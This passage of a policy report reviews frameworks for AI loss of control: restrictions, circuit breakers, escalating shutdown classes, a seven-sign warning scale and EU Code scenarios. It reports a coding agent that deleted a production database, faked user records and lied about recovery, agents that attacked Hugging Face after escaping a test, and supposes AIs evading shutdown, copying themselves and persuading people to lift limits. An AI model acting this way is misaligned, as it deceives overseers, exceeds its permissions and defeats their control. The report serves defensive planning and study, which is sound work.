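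The Playbook identifies two further weaknesses of restrictions. They make an AI less useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to relax them. Future systems may also persuade people to grant more access or find a way around the limits. Stix and colleagues expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough ability and access to cause loss of control and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They therefore also recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

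### Planning for accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher concentrates on what to do once control has been lost. He first asks whether regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, no emergency plan can help, so people have to prevent the loss of control beforehand. For example, robots could have hardware that needs regular authorisation from people to keep working, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a computer network.

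He divides cases where recovery is possible into accidental ones, where the harm comes from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them, and adversarial ones, where an AI is trying to undermine human control.

To guard against accidents, people need to set up circuit breakers in advance, like the automatic trading pause in the flash crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when conditions become unsafe. The breakers have to be automatic because agents can interact faster than people can meet to decide what to do. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

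An adversary can adapt to an automatic response, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation instead. Responders begin by isolating particular systems and move on to wider shutdowns if necessary, with more senior officials authorising each step. They keep every measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. His three severity classes depend on how much infrastructure they have to restrict:

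| Class | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restrictions | Automatic kill switches, isolation and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems and use of other AI against the threat |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power and an international response |
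| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would generally not let an automatic system trigger them, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He suggests that authorities use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measures would do.

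This rule makes sense for an accident, but applying it to damage an adversary has already done could be a mistake. Gruetzemacher himself describes a short period after an AI escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. The AI may have done almost no harm by then, but that is when it is easiest to stop. Authorities would have to consider the damage they expect if they wait.

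His accidental category is also too broad for a single remedy. It includes gradual disempowerment, but circuit breakers are designed to halt a fast process and restart it soon afterwards. If a government agency switched off its benefits system for an hour and then restarted it, the agency would depend on the system just as much as before.

### If responders misjudge the case

Gruetzemacher says that telling accidents from attacks is very important, but he leaves how to do it for later work. In the payments failure, a circuit breaker might stop all the agents for ten minutes. If the cause was an accident, engineers could change the rule that made the agents withhold money and then restart them. But if a hostile agent had stopped the payments, a quick restart would let it attack again, now with information about how the circuit breaker worked. A hostile AI might also have left copies of itself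 on other devices, ready to run once restrictions ended.

Officials could also do harm by making the opposite mistake and treating an accident as an attack. They might keep payments switched off for days while they searched for an adversary that didn't exist, and shops and employers would suffer even though engineers could have fixed the fault in an hour.

Officials can justify keeping payments shut down without being sure that they face an attack. Suppose that each day without payments costs $1 billion, a search that would reliably find a hostile agent takes five days, and restarting with such an agent still in the system would cost $100 billion. Waiting for the search costs $5 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%. A backup system that halved the daily cost would lower that threshold to 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Gruetzemacher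 wants governments to prepare for the effects of their own emergency measures. Leaders are also more likely to order a shutdown in time if it would cost less.

The best compromise may be to pause systems automatically and restart them cautiously. Pausing is a reasonable first step in either case, and Gruetzemacher recommends bringing systems back in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. Responders may need that time just to learn whose AI they are dealing with. OpenAI, for example, took more than a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

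### Seven signs and six levels

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a warning system that could give responders more notice. It borrows from the methods American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts first decide what to look for, and then record evidence that it is happening. The institute chose seven signs of possible loss of control:

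- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of people, especially vulnerable ones
- deception
- attempts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while the system is in use

The signs feed into a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What analysts have observed |
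|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents, or two or more signs together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls no longer work, corrective measures fail and people suffer harm on a large scale |

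The institute takes no position on the current level, and its examples show how hard choosing one would be. It reports that the coding agent that deleted a production database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The institute counts this as deception, scheming and self-preservation. Three signs in one case, along with concealment and harm, suggest Level 4, but the institute also calls the incident isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. The full description of Level 4 joins its conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case has to meet.

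The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on the scale because it began in a controlled test, as at Level 1, but the agents did real damage to another company. A scale based on where a behaviour occurs needs a rule for agents that escape the test.

Most of the signs also concern an AI that misbehaves, so growing dependence on an obedient system might produce none of them. To get warning of the slow routes, a government would have to monitor people as well, for instance by checking each year whether an agency's staff could still do their work without the AI.

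### Scenarios under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a reason to use such methods. A company that signs the Code agrees to write scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, including loss of control. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be appropriate, but the Code doesn't set a standard for either. The company uses the scenarios to model how harm could arise and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate doesn't have to be a number, so a company that lacks the data for a calculation can describe the risk in words.

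An STPA scenario would state who could stop an agent, what information they would need and how much time they would have. A company could then test whether its staff receive that information in time. A story in which an agent escapes and causes havoc would be a poor start for this work.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that neither the Code nor California's law on advanced AI defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight. One company might write only about superintelligence and another only about coding agents, which would make it hard for a regulator to compare their safety.

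### Have any of these tools been tested?

STPA has the strongest record, but most of it comes from systems without AI, where it has found hazards that other methods missed. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute used a diagram from Leveson's book as a starting point for some of its work on loss of control, according to *Engineering a Safer World*. Neither Barrett's team nor Carlucci's tested its findings in a working AI company. Carlucci and colleagues say a company could get more specific results by applying the same methods to its own operating data.

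The Playbook's advice to grant only necessary permissions is well established in computer security, but Stix and colleagues don't report a trial of their whole framework. Gruetzemacher says his plan needs significant further work before anyone could use it.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through a simulated crisis involving AI. The exercises revealed large gaps in understanding of loss of control and helped the institute choose its seven signs, but they didn't test whether the warning levels help people make better decisions. None of these publications reports that anyone has used its tools to manage a real loss of control.

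In a better exercise, the organisers would give several teams the same simulated payments failure, but give only half of them the warning levels and response plan. They could make the cause an accident for some teams and a hostile agent for others, without telling them which. They could then measure how long each team took to recognise the cause and how many teams restarted the payments too soon.
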